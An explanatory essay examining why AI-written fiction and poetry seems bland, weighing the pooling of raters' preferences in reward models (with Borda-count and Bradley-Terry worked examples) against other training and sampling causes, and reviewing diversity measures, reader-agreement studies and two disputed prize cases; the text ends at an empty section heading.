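# Why AI-generated fiction and poetry is bland: separating the averaging of readers' tastes from other causes

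## What does it mean to call AI fiction and poetry bland, and where could it come from?

People use chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write stories and poems, and readers often call the results bland. The plots end happily, the poems fall into rhymed quatrains, and a second story on the same subject is much like the first. One explanation is that companies fit the models to the pooled judgments of many readers, and a story that nobody dislikes can get a higher average rating than one that some readers love and others hate. Rival explanations involve other steps in making a chat model.

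### From raw text to a finished story

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a neural network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model can continue many kinds of text, from sonnets to letters of complaint, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. One suspected cause of blandness at this stage is that prediction favours the phrases writers use most, which are close to clichés by definition.

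In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to imitate example answers written by hired people or another model. If the example stories come from a few writers, or from an older chat model, the new model may adopt their style before anyone has rated its outputs.

The next possible source is the preference pairs. A rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the company collects many of these judgments. Raters may favor bland answers because they share a liking for familiar text (typicality bias), because they are hurrying through piecework, or because they are following instructions to mark down anything harmful.

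A second network, the reward model, learns from these marks to give any text a single score. A formula converts the difference between two texts' scores into the probability that one will win the comparison. The training data usually doesn't identify which rater made each mark, so the raters' preferences are pooled, which could favour the text that offends no one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference model (the model at the start of this stage), to keep it from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result by training on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Under either method,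 the model's probability may concentrate on a few kinds of output (mode collapse), and this could happen even if all raters had identical taste.

The last step is sampling, in which software draws each next word using probabilities supplied by the finished model. A setting called temperature changes those probabilities. Values below 1 favour the likely words more strongly, and values above 1 favour them less. A service that runs its model at a low temperature could make a varied model look monotonous.

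### Three complaints under one word

"Bland" covers at least three complaints. The first is low diversity, which means that many outputs for one prompt resemble each other, so readers can only notice it by comparing several texts. The second is inoffensiveness, which means that a single story avoids what some readers would dislike, such as dark themes, unhappy endings or a strong style. The third is stock style, which means that the same names, phrases, rhymes and sentence patterns recur across different prompts.

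Low diversity, inoffensiveness and stock style are different faults, and a model can have one without the other two. Suppose someone asks three models for a story about a retired fisherman, ten times each. The first model has only low diversity. It returns ten versions of one tale, in which the old man drowns his brother and feels nothing. The tale is far from inoffensive, and it shares no phrase or mannerism with the model's stories about astronauts and tax inspectors. The second model is only inoffensive. Its ten plots differ, including a boat race, a lost letter and a quarrel over a dog, and the wording is fresh and varied, but every story ends in reconciliation. The third model has only a stock style. Its plots differ widely and several are brutal, but every story, including those about astronauts and tax inspectors, has a woman named Elara in it and ends with a sentence about silence.

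Much of the dispute over causes comes from measuring one of these complaints and explaining another. Gwern's essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticises existing benchmarks for scoring texts one at a time, which misses mode collapse, and for ignoring differences between people and "maximizing the lowest common denominator of popularity". Mode collapse and averaged taste can occur separately. A model that returned the same savage and brilliant poem on every request would be completely collapsed, but averaged taste would be an odd explanation for it. A reward model that had learned averaged taste might give equally high scores to a thousand gentle stories with little else in common. So finding that a model's outputs resemble each other is not yet evidence that averaging readers' tastes caused the resemblance, and disagreement among raters does not explain why the name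 Elara keeps turning up.

### What the measures catch and miss

The commonest measure of low diversity starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar content lie close together. For $n$ outputs with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr),$$

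where the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The measure is cheap, and it is easy to misread, because any two answers to one question share a topic and a vocabulary whatever else they do.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues argued that language models converge on the same answers to open-ended requests. They treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared it with the median for answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. In September 2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, used a stricter baseline of pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The median similarity of those pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed the 0.8 mark. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three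 times as often, so some evidence of convergence remained, but a good part of the reported sameness was only the similarity between any two answers to one question. Embeddings can also overstate how unusual a model is. In a pilot for Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026), Ernie 4.5 ranked as the most unusual model on an embedding measure, but inspection showed that the distance came from its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh restricted it to one-word answers, it ranked in the more conventional half of the group.

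The Vendi score is meant to measure how many distinct outputs a set contains. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarity between every pair of texts, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing $K$ by the number of texts $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1 and behave like the shares of separate groups. The score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$. Ten stories score 1 if they are all identical, 2 if they form two unrelated batches of five identical stories, and 10 if they have nothing in common.

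The Vendi score is more intuitive than an average distance, but any errors in the similarities used to compute it carry over, and it doesn't show how the stories are divided among groups. Suppose that eighty of a hundred stories are identical and the other twenty form four unrelated batches of five. The set scores about 2.2, almost the same as a set split into two equal halves, though a reader would describe the two very differently. Answers to a request for a metaphor involving time showed the same ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues had described them as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 new answers by what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket. Because the effective number of images can hide this kind of imbalance, they report it together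 with the share of the most common image. Neither the Vendi score nor the mean distance measures quality, so a model that wrote nonsense could do well on both.

To measure inoffensiveness, researchers can look at emotional arcs. They divide a story into consecutive sections, score each from negative to positive with a word list or a language model, and plot the scores. If a model's curves barely dip and always end high, it tends to write mild plots and happy endings. Arcs are a poor guide to irony (a word list scores laughter at a funeral as cheerful), and a short poem provides little text to score. They also don't measure the prose at all, so a drab tragedy and a great one can have the same arc. Arcs are still useful, but only for a narrow purpose. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of the field,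 similarly recommends separate measures for single attributes of narrative instead of one benchmark for "narrative quality".

Another measure is ratings, either from experts such as novelists and editors or from lay readers. Only ratings measure whether a text is good, but they have two limitations. A rater who reads one story at a time cannot notice low diversity, and will recognise stock style, such as the repeated use of the name Elara, only after reading enough machine prose elsewhere. An average rating also hides the difference between a story that everyone finds passable and one that some readers love and others dislike, and the pooling explanation depends on that difference. Expert and lay scores may also diverge, and neither group is simply wrong when they do.

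### A disputed prize

A team of readers and then a panel under the novelist Louise Doughty cut 7,806 entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). The magazine Granta published the five in May 2026. Readers on social media soon claimed, because of its stock style, that a chat model had written one of them, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir.

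In the New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), one of the first people to accuse Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", a heavy user of AI systems, listed the signs: sentences built on "Not X, not Y, but Z", similes that make less sense the longer one looks at them ("The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink"), and frequent mentions of humming. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, rated the story entirely machine-written. Nazir denied it and said that a chronic illness keeps him from working long at a desk, so he dictates nearly everything to his phone. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five winners at length and reviewed their working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On June 22 it announced that it was satisfied AI had not written the stories, and Nazir then won the overall prize, according to The Indian Express'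 *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026). Granta has said that it will no longer publish the regional winners.

A second case followed in October, when The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged nearly all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that he denied the claim and suggested that detection software is biased. The prize's board later cleared him after interviews and an expert analysis of his drafts' metadata, according to allAfrica's *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations*.

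Because both authors were cleared, neither story can be used as an example of what current models write. The Commonwealth case still helps clarify the word "bland". If the foundation is right, a person wrote prose with features that an experienced reader takes for a machine's, and expert judges preferred it to thousands of other stories. If the detector was right, those judges chose a story written in a machine's stock style. Either way, the judges who praised the story's "polished and confident" prose were assessing one text, while the accusers were objecting to its likeness to other texts they had read.

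### Are the models of 2026 still bland?

The most current evidence of low diversity comes from Parikh and concerns single words. He put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each, and asked for one-word replies. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to autumn 2026 releases such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh counted exact matches, so the objection to embeddings does not apply to this result.

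People's answers vary more than the models'. In older surveys that asked American students to list members of a category, 31% named oak first when listing trees. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The procedures differ, and students from around 2004 are a narrow sample of humanity, though a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers. The gap remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote instead of counting all eight of its answers. By that count, in the 14 categories where he had the full human figures, the effective number of answers per category was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

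Newer models are not reliably less conventional. Parikh scores each model by how improbable its answers are among those of all the other models, in bits, where one bit more means answers half as likely. A lower score therefore means more conventional answers. The GPT line fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude models fell to 1.00 with Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all, and then partly recovered, to 1.98 with Sonnet 5.5 but only 1.35 with Opus 5.5. In the open models that he could test after each stage of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved answers the most towards the common ones.

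The time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected are closer to literature, and one image also dominates these answers, which came from 15 recent Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. They caution that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that changing the prompt was enough to raise the measured diversity. Poets have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and without a matching set of metaphors from people, we can't tell how far the models' 80% exceeds the human share.

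The evidence that current models write inoffensively and in a stock style is weaker, because much of it predates them. The humming that the New Statesman's contributor looked for also appears in a story by an OpenAI model that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted in March 2025. Gwern's complaints about rhyming quatrains and tidy morals concern the models of 2024. Parikh's test does not cover tone or style, so a model's preference for oak does not show that its stories still end in reconciliation.

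## What does pooling many readers' preferences do to a reward model?

The claim that pooling favours inoffensive stories is largely mathematical, and small examples are enough to show when it holds and when it fails.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually turn scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If texts $a$ and $b$ have scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

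$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

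The formula suits a single rater who is sometimes inconsistent, but developers apply it to the combined choices of many raters. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the reward function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices but who may not resemble any actual reader.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to many readers' pooled preferences ranks texts in the same order as Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it and half a point for every tie. Ordering texts by their total points is the same as ordering them by their average rank, or by the chance that a random reader prefers each text to a random rival.

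The reason is fairly simple. For $m$ texts, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$W(a)=\lambda\,r(a)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr)$$

for every text $a$. Here $W(a)$ is the win rate in the data, with each text counted as tying with itself, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a small penalty on large scores. Leave out the penalty, and the equation requires each text's predicted win rate to equal its actual one. The right-hand side rises with $r(a)$ and is the same function for every text, so a text with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The identity is much older than chat models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. It doesn't depend on having a separate reward model either,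 since DPO is equivalent to RLHF in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of texts, and a reward model that can give each text any score. The penalty guarantees that a best fit exists, because without it a text that won every comparison would have no finite best score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. They train on few comparisons per text, and they score all texts with one set of parameters, so a change that raises one text's score also moves others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can put two texts in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. Borda count always orders such a pair correctly. The theorem therefore describes the ranking that the training objective pushes a reward model toward,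 but a particular model may rank texts differently.

### Four stories and three kinds of reader

Suppose three equal-sized groups of readers compare a horror story, a savage satire, an experimental monologue and a gentle tale. Each group loves a different one of the three bold stories, dislikes the other two equally, and ranks the gentle tale second.

When raters compare the gentle tale with the horror story, the horror readers choose horror and the other two groups choose the gentle tale, so the gentle tale wins 2/3 of the time. It wins at the same rate against the satire and the monologue. When raters compare two bold stories, such as the horror story and the satire, each story's fans choose it and the third group splits evenly, so each story wins half the time. Averaged over all three opponents, the gentle tale's win rate is 2/3 and each bold story's is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, or 4/9.

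To find the scores, give every bold story 0 and the gentle tale $g$. Ignoring the small penalty, we need $\sigma(g)=2/3$, and so

$$g=\ln\frac{2/3}{1/3}=\ln 2\approx 0.69.$$

These four scores reproduce all six pairwise probabilities exactly. Every reader in the example likes some other story better than the gentle tale, but the developer would see no misfit, because a population of identical readers who slightly but inconsistently preferred gentle tales would produce the same data.

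Without the monologue and its admirers, two groups remain. The gentle tale beats the horror story among satire readers and loses to it among horror readers, so it wins half the time. All three remaining stories tie, and pooling gives the gentle tale no advantage. With $k$ equal groups of this kind, the gentle tale beats each bold story with probability $(k-1)/k$, and its lead is $\ln(k-1)$. The gentle tale therefore benefits from disagreement only when readers split into more than two groups.

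The sizes of the groups matter too. If there are two groups and 60% of readers are horror readers, the horror story wins. With three groups, the gentle tale's average win rate is 2/3 whatever the sizes of the groups, and the horror story overtakes it only once horror readers exceed 60%. If they make up 55%, most readers prefer the horror story to the gentle tale, yet the gentle tale still gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and cite the classic criticism that Borda count can advantage "bland responses over distinctive ones".

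Collecting the labels differently can reverse that last result. Many developers take a majority vote among raters on each pair and train only on the outcome. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks texts by the number of head-to-head contests they win. When horror readers make up 55% of the group, the horror story wins all its contests and comes first. With three equal groups, the gentle tale wins all its contests, and only the penalty on large scores keeps its lead finite. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. To find out which rule applies to its data, a developer would have to look at the labelling procedure as well as the formula.

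The example also depends heavily on everyone ranking the gentle tale second. If readers preferred the other groups' bold stories to the gentle tale, everyone would rank it last and it would get the lowest score. Borda count rewards whatever most readers prefer to the alternatives, mild or not, and whether bland fiction is in that position is an empirical question.

### Ratings instead of comparisons

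A developer could ask for ratings out of ten and fit the reward model to those. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares fitting recovers the mean rating of each text. Suppose readers give 9 to the story they love, 2 to those they dislike and 6 to the gentle tale. With three groups of readers, a bold story averages (9 + 2 + 2)/3, about 4.3, and the gentle tale wins with 6. With two groups, a bold story averages 5.5, so the gentle tale still wins, although comparisons gave a tie.

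| Equal taste groups | Gentle tale beats a bold story | Its lead in score | Mean rating, bold | Mean rating, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.69 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1.10 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 2.20 | 2.7 | 6 |

The last three columns respond differently to the ratings chosen for the example. If the ratings were 10, 4 and 2 instead, the mean with three groups would favour the bold stories, 4.7 to 4. The lead from comparisons would remain 0.69, because no reader's order of the stories would change. A comparison records which story a reader prefers, but not by how much. In the four-story example, a text's Borda count is its average percentile in readers' private rankings, so a reader's favourite earns the same credit whether it is the best thing he has read in years or only the best of the four.

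Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which comparisons favour a milder text over the one with the highest average rating. The first of three options is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the others. The second is worth 3 to 90% of them and 1 to the others, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first has the highest mean (6, against 2.8 and 2) and beats each of the other two in 60% of comparisons. But the second gets the highest learned score, because it beats the third 90% of the time, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for the first.

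They also checked the theory in a simulation with options that were numbers between 0 and 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The mean value therefore keeps rising up to 1, while Borda count peaks just below 0.8, at the best option that nobody rejects. Their reward model's scores closely followed Borda count. The simulation is a fair small-scale illustration of the pooling explanation, though it used numbers instead of texts and a formula instead of human raters.

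Their experiment with real text is less direct. They trained reward models based on Llama 2, Meta's open language model, on comparisons that raters had made by two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested the reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, and the one trained on harmlessness alone did so in 4%. A model trained on both kinds of judgment, without being told which was which, did so in 25%. Pooling therefore produced a compromise in a real reward model when the training data hid a conflict. But the conflict was between two instructions rather than two tastes, and GPT-3.5 had supplied half of the labels.

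So far the readers have always chosen the text they like better. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each reader follows a personal Bradley-Terry model and chooses more consistently when the difference in liking is larger. The choices then partly reflect how strongly readers prefer one text to another. In the two-group example, horror readers prefer the horror story to the gentle tale by 3 points, and satire readers prefer the gentle tale by 4, so satire readers choose their favorite more consistently. If a one-point difference in rating means a half-point difference in a reader's Bradley-Terry score, the gentle tale wins 53% of the time instead of tying.

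The information is still incomplete, and Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as the ratio of the best average satisfaction a developer could achieve to the average that the trained model delivers. Let $s$ be how sharply readers' choices respond to differences in how much they like the texts. For large $s$, the worst-case ratio under Borda count is at least about $s$, and no method that takes one comparison from each reader can guarantee a ratio below about $s/2$. These figures are for the least favourable population of readers, and they don't show whether the texts that lose out are bold or mild.

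Choosing the mild response may not be a mistake. Halpern and colleagues consider one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, so both average 2. A developer who multiplies people's satisfactions instead of adding them, a standard way to give more weight to the worse off, will choose the first. That seems right for a model that writes one condolence card for everyone, but less so for a novel, since readers can choose a different one.

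### Which stories the raters see

A text's average win rate depends on which texts it is compared with, so the choice of candidates can decide the winner. In the three-option case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the divisive first option lost to the milder second one only because the second did so well against the third. Without the third option, the divisive one wins by 60 to 40, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

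Adding candidates can also help a bold story. Suppose three weak imitations of the horror story are added to the original four stories. Every reader prefers the horror story to its imitations. Horror readers prefer the imitations to the gentle tale, and all other readers rank them last. The gentle tale's average win rate stays at 2/3. The horror story beats its imitations every time, so its rate rises from 4/9 to 13/18, about 0.72, and it ranks first.

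Procaccia and colleagues produced a similar reversal with text. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions scored those about romance highest. After the researchers added near-duplicates of some descriptions, those about art scored highest. The experiment used simulated annotators and only one prompt, and the researchers make no claim about how common near-duplicates are in practice. Halpern and colleagues expect them to arise routinely, because the candidate responses come from a language model whose outputs cluster around a few kinds of answer.

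Low diversity in the reference model can therefore affect which taste in fiction the reward model favors. If the model that supplies the candidates writes ten gentle stories for every horror story, raters have few chances to reward horror, and the reward model's scores for bold writing will be mostly extrapolation. Raters' choices between one mild story and another reveal very little about whether they wanted mild stories.

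### Choosing a middling text

In the four-story example, the reward model scores whole texts. The gentle tale wins because it was already among the candidates and two-thirds of readers preferred it to each rival. Pooling here doesn't mix readers' favourite texts together, though people sometimes describe it that way. A story that combined horror, satire and monologue would be a fifth candidate, and all three groups might hate it.

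Generalization can lead a reward model to favor texts milder than any that raters saw. A simple reward model adds up weighted features of a text. If dread attracts a third of readers and repels the rest, its weight will be negative, as will the weights of savagery and odd punctuation. A story with even less of all three than the gentle tale could then score higher. That would be an extrapolation error in addition to the effect of pooling, because no rater expressed a preference for such a story.

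If pooling readers' preferences makes a chat model's stories bland, few readers should love or hate them. Ratings of any one story should cluster in the middle, whereas a bolder story with the same average would get both high and low ratings. A low average would not be enough to confirm this explanation, since bad writing also gets low averages.

The other main prediction is that a model trained for one taste group should write bolder fiction. If the reward model is fit to horror readers alone, the horror story beats the gentle tale in every comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward models, each aligned with a coherent part of the population's preferences. If the pooling explanation is right, such a set should bring back some of the missing stories, though a group that loves gentle tales would still get gentle tales. If separate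 training for each group produced the same mild fiction for all of them, pooling could not be the cause. The size of the effect on a finished model also depends on how strongly later training acts on a lead as small as 0.69.

### When the disagreement is only error

Readers can also disagree because they make mistakes, even when their tastes are the same. Suppose all readers would, on careful reflection, prefer the horror story to the gentle tale, but each misjudges one comparison in three through haste or inattention. A single judgment is then right 67% of the time, and a majority of 101 independent judgments is right more than 99.9% of the time. Pooling corrects for the mistakes here, and the horror story gets the higher score, as it should.

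Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If raters' deviations from the mean are independent and identically distributed across texts, then under mild conditions the learned scores rank texts by their mean value. Taste groups violate the requirement of identical distributions, since in the example ratings of the horror story range from 2 to 9 while ratings of the gentle tale are always 6.

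*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that designers who should be tracking a population's preferences may still remove outlying annotators, or average out the remaining differences as noise. With fiction, the annotators they remove could be the only ones who admire an unusual story.

A two-thirds majority for one text can come from groups of readers with different, stable tastes or from readers who share one taste but sometimes judge carelessly, and pooled comparisons alone cannot show a developer which. It would help to give the same raters the same pair again once they have had time to forget their first answer. In the four-story example, readers who compared the gentle tale with the horror story would repeat their choice every time. If they instead shared one taste and erred independently in a third of their judgments, they would repeat it only five times in nine.

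## How much do readers of fiction and poetry disagree?

If every reader ranked stories in the same order, pooling their preferences would not hurt any of them, because the story with the highest score would be everyone's favourite. The amount of disagreement therefore limits how much readers can lose from pooling. The actual loss may be well below that limit, because some disagreement comes only from careless judgments, which pooling helps to correct.

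### Shared taste, personal taste and error

Suppose reader $i$ rates story $j$ on occasion $t$. Psychologists who study taste treat the rating as a sum:

$$y_{ijt}=\mu+c_i+s_j+p_{ij}+e_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $c_i$ is the reader's general generosity, which doesn't affect how she ranks stories. The term $s_j$ is how much readers as a whole like the story, and $p_{ij}$ is how much more or less this reader likes it than they do. The last term, $e_{ijt}$, is error, meaning whatever would change if she rated the story again. Write $S$, $P$ and $E$ for the variances of shared taste, personal taste and error. Across many stories, the correlation between two readers, and between one reader's first and second ratings, should be

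$$r_{\text{between}}=\frac{S}{S+P+E},\qquad r_{\text{repeat}}=\frac{S+P}{S+P+E}.$$

Separating personal taste from error requires a second round of ratings from the same readers, because a single round gives only the correlation between different readers. Suppose that correlation is 0.30. If the repeat correlation is also 0.30, the readers have no personal taste and 70% of the variance is error. If the repeat correlation is 0.90, 60% of the variance is personal taste and 10% is error. Pooling the ratings would be harmless in the first case but could do a lot of harm in the second.

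In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated twice how dominant faces looked. The ratings correlated at 0.37 between raters and at 0.62 between a rater's two attempts. By the formulas above, about 37% of the variance was shared, 25% was personal and 38% was error. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* applied the same kind of analysis to two sessions of ratings and found that personal taste had a much larger share for abstract art than for faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* attributes 59% to 75% of the stable variance to personal taste, depending on the type of voice. But the listeners' first and second ratings correlated at only 0.49 on average, so personal taste made up perhaps a third of all the variance, and error about half.

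No comparable split for poems or stories seems to exist. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards had about a hundred literature students write down their impressions of 13 poems, and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. *On Elementary Affective Decisions* reports that a later reanalysis and two new studies of his poems together found significant agreement on 37 of 40 scales. Weak agreement can be statistically significant, particularly with many readers, so this shows only that some agreement exists. There is also some evidence that readers differ in lasting ways. *Neural substrates of ambiguity and beauty in haiku poetry* cites studies in which ratings of haiku depended on the reader's capacity for mental imagery, openness to experience and attitude to ambiguity.

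### Sixty readers and two accuracy figures

For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) hired 60 readers through the freelancing site Upwork. Each reader chose between two passages 100 times, and three readers judged each of the 2,000 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from out-of-copyright books, modern novels, Reddit stories, poems and workshop fiction. A language model had written one of the passages in 600 of the pairs.

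Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It averaged 0.14 and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across the groups of readers who judged the same pairs. If readers choose the first and second passages about equally often, a κ of 0.14 means two readers agree on about 57% of pairs.

The rate at which readers agree gives a rough upper limit on how much pooling their preferences could lose. If a fraction $q$ of readers prefer one passage, two random readers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while a single score can match at most the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. When agreement averages 57%, the majority's share must average between 57% and 69%. Even a perfect pooled score would therefore fail to match 31% to 43% of individual choices. These mismatches would all be losses if readers disagreed because of stable taste, but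 none would be if they disagreed because of error.

Chung and colleagues also trained models to predict the choices, with an accuracy of 75.8% for personal preferences and 67.7% for collective ones. They trained each personal model on 90 of one reader's choices and tested it on that reader's other ten. They trained the collective model on the majority choice of each pair's three readers and tested it on the majority choice for other pairs. Since the 67.7% doesn't measure how often the collective model predicts an individual reader's choice, the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much knowing a reader's taste improves predictions.

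The personal figure is also probably too high. The researchers ran ten rounds of training and kept the results from the round that scored best on the test pairs. If every round were random guessing, the best of ten would average about 74% on ten pairs but only about 55% on the 200 pairs in each collective test. The real inflation must be smaller, because successive rounds of training resemble one another, but it still favours the personal models.

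The same paper also includes a closer comparison. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the text, was trained on a reader's other choices and predicted that reader's choices 62.4% of the time, with no selection of rounds. Another model started from weights common to all readers and adjusted them according to a survey of each reader's habits and tastes. It also reached 62.4%, and 63.4% for readers whose choices were not in its training data. The second model's figures come from much larger test sets, so selecting the best round would inflate them less. A reader's own choices therefore predicted their taste no better than other people's choices combined with a survey. But ninety choices are few for learning anyone's taste, so the tie doesn't rule out personal taste.

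Prompted chat models, by contrast, predict the majority's choice more accurately than individual readers' choices. OpenAI's o4-mini, given no examples, predicted the majority's choice about as well as the specially trained model did. It predicted an individual reader's choices correctly only 61.4% of the time, even when given a profile based on 90 of that reader's earlier choices.

The readers shared some tastes. As a group, they favoured suspense and vivid sensory imagery and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. Only six of the 60 chose the human passages more often than the machine-written ones. When Chung and colleagues grouped the readers by preference, most had fairly mild tastes, and a few small groups had strong ones. One reader cared far more about dialogue than anyone else. These results don't show how readers feel about dark plots or unhappy endings, because a 150-word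 passage is too short to include a full plot.

### Do readers fall into types?

In the four-story example, comparisons gave the gentle tale an advantage only when there were at least three taste groups, so it matters whether real readers form such groups. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, coherence and changes in emotion, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from them. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most in each reader's model. The readers fell into two groups, a mostly lay group that prioritized readability and rich language and a mostly expert group that gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion.

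The profiles are hard to compare because each dataset used one kind of reader and its own set of texts. Sixty-eight of the 101 readers were business students rating film synopses, while the critics rated other synopses or stories that included fiction from The New Yorker. A feature can predict a reader's preferences only if it varies among the texts she reads, so some of the difference between the profiles may come from the datasets. The importance measure also doesn't distinguish liking a feature from disliking it. A reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could have the same profile, even though their preferences would offset each other when pooled.

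### Seven readers who barely agree

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a smaller study in which seven students of English or psychology all compared the same 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a counterpart without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The students chose the better story overall and on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity, and could not declare a tie.

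Their average agreement was 0.070 on Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, is 0 at chance level. Pairs of readers agreed 53.9% of the time. The researchers argue that the readers had different standards and weren't simply careless. They fitted a regression for each reader to see which of the five qualities predicted her overall choice, and the weights differed considerably. Two readers relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while another two gave positive weight to most of the qualities. For six of the seven, the overall choice also matched at least one quality well (κ of 0.47 to 0.83).

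The regressions are weaker evidence than they look. A reader's hasty impression of a pair may colour all six of her answers, so they could be consistent even if she would choose the other story next month. The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but seven readers choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60. An earlier, more cautious version of the paper listed noise and a rating scale too coarse for such similar stories among the possible reasons for the disagreement.

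The readers' overall preferences are better evidence of stable taste. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. Someone choosing at random would almost never reach 80% over 60 pairs, and the stories were randomly ordered, so a habit of picking the one on the left can't explain it either.

The researchers' statistical model can partly make this split. It estimates how much the readers' common view varies from pair to pair (a median variance of 0.28) and how much readers differ in their general leaning toward one AI model (0.38). In a logistic model, the rest of the variance in each choice is fixed at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. On this scale, shared taste accounts for about 7% of the variance and general leanings for about 10%. The other 83% combines error with personal taste for particular stories, and separating the two would require readers to judge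 the same pairs more than once.

### Why other studies report more agreement

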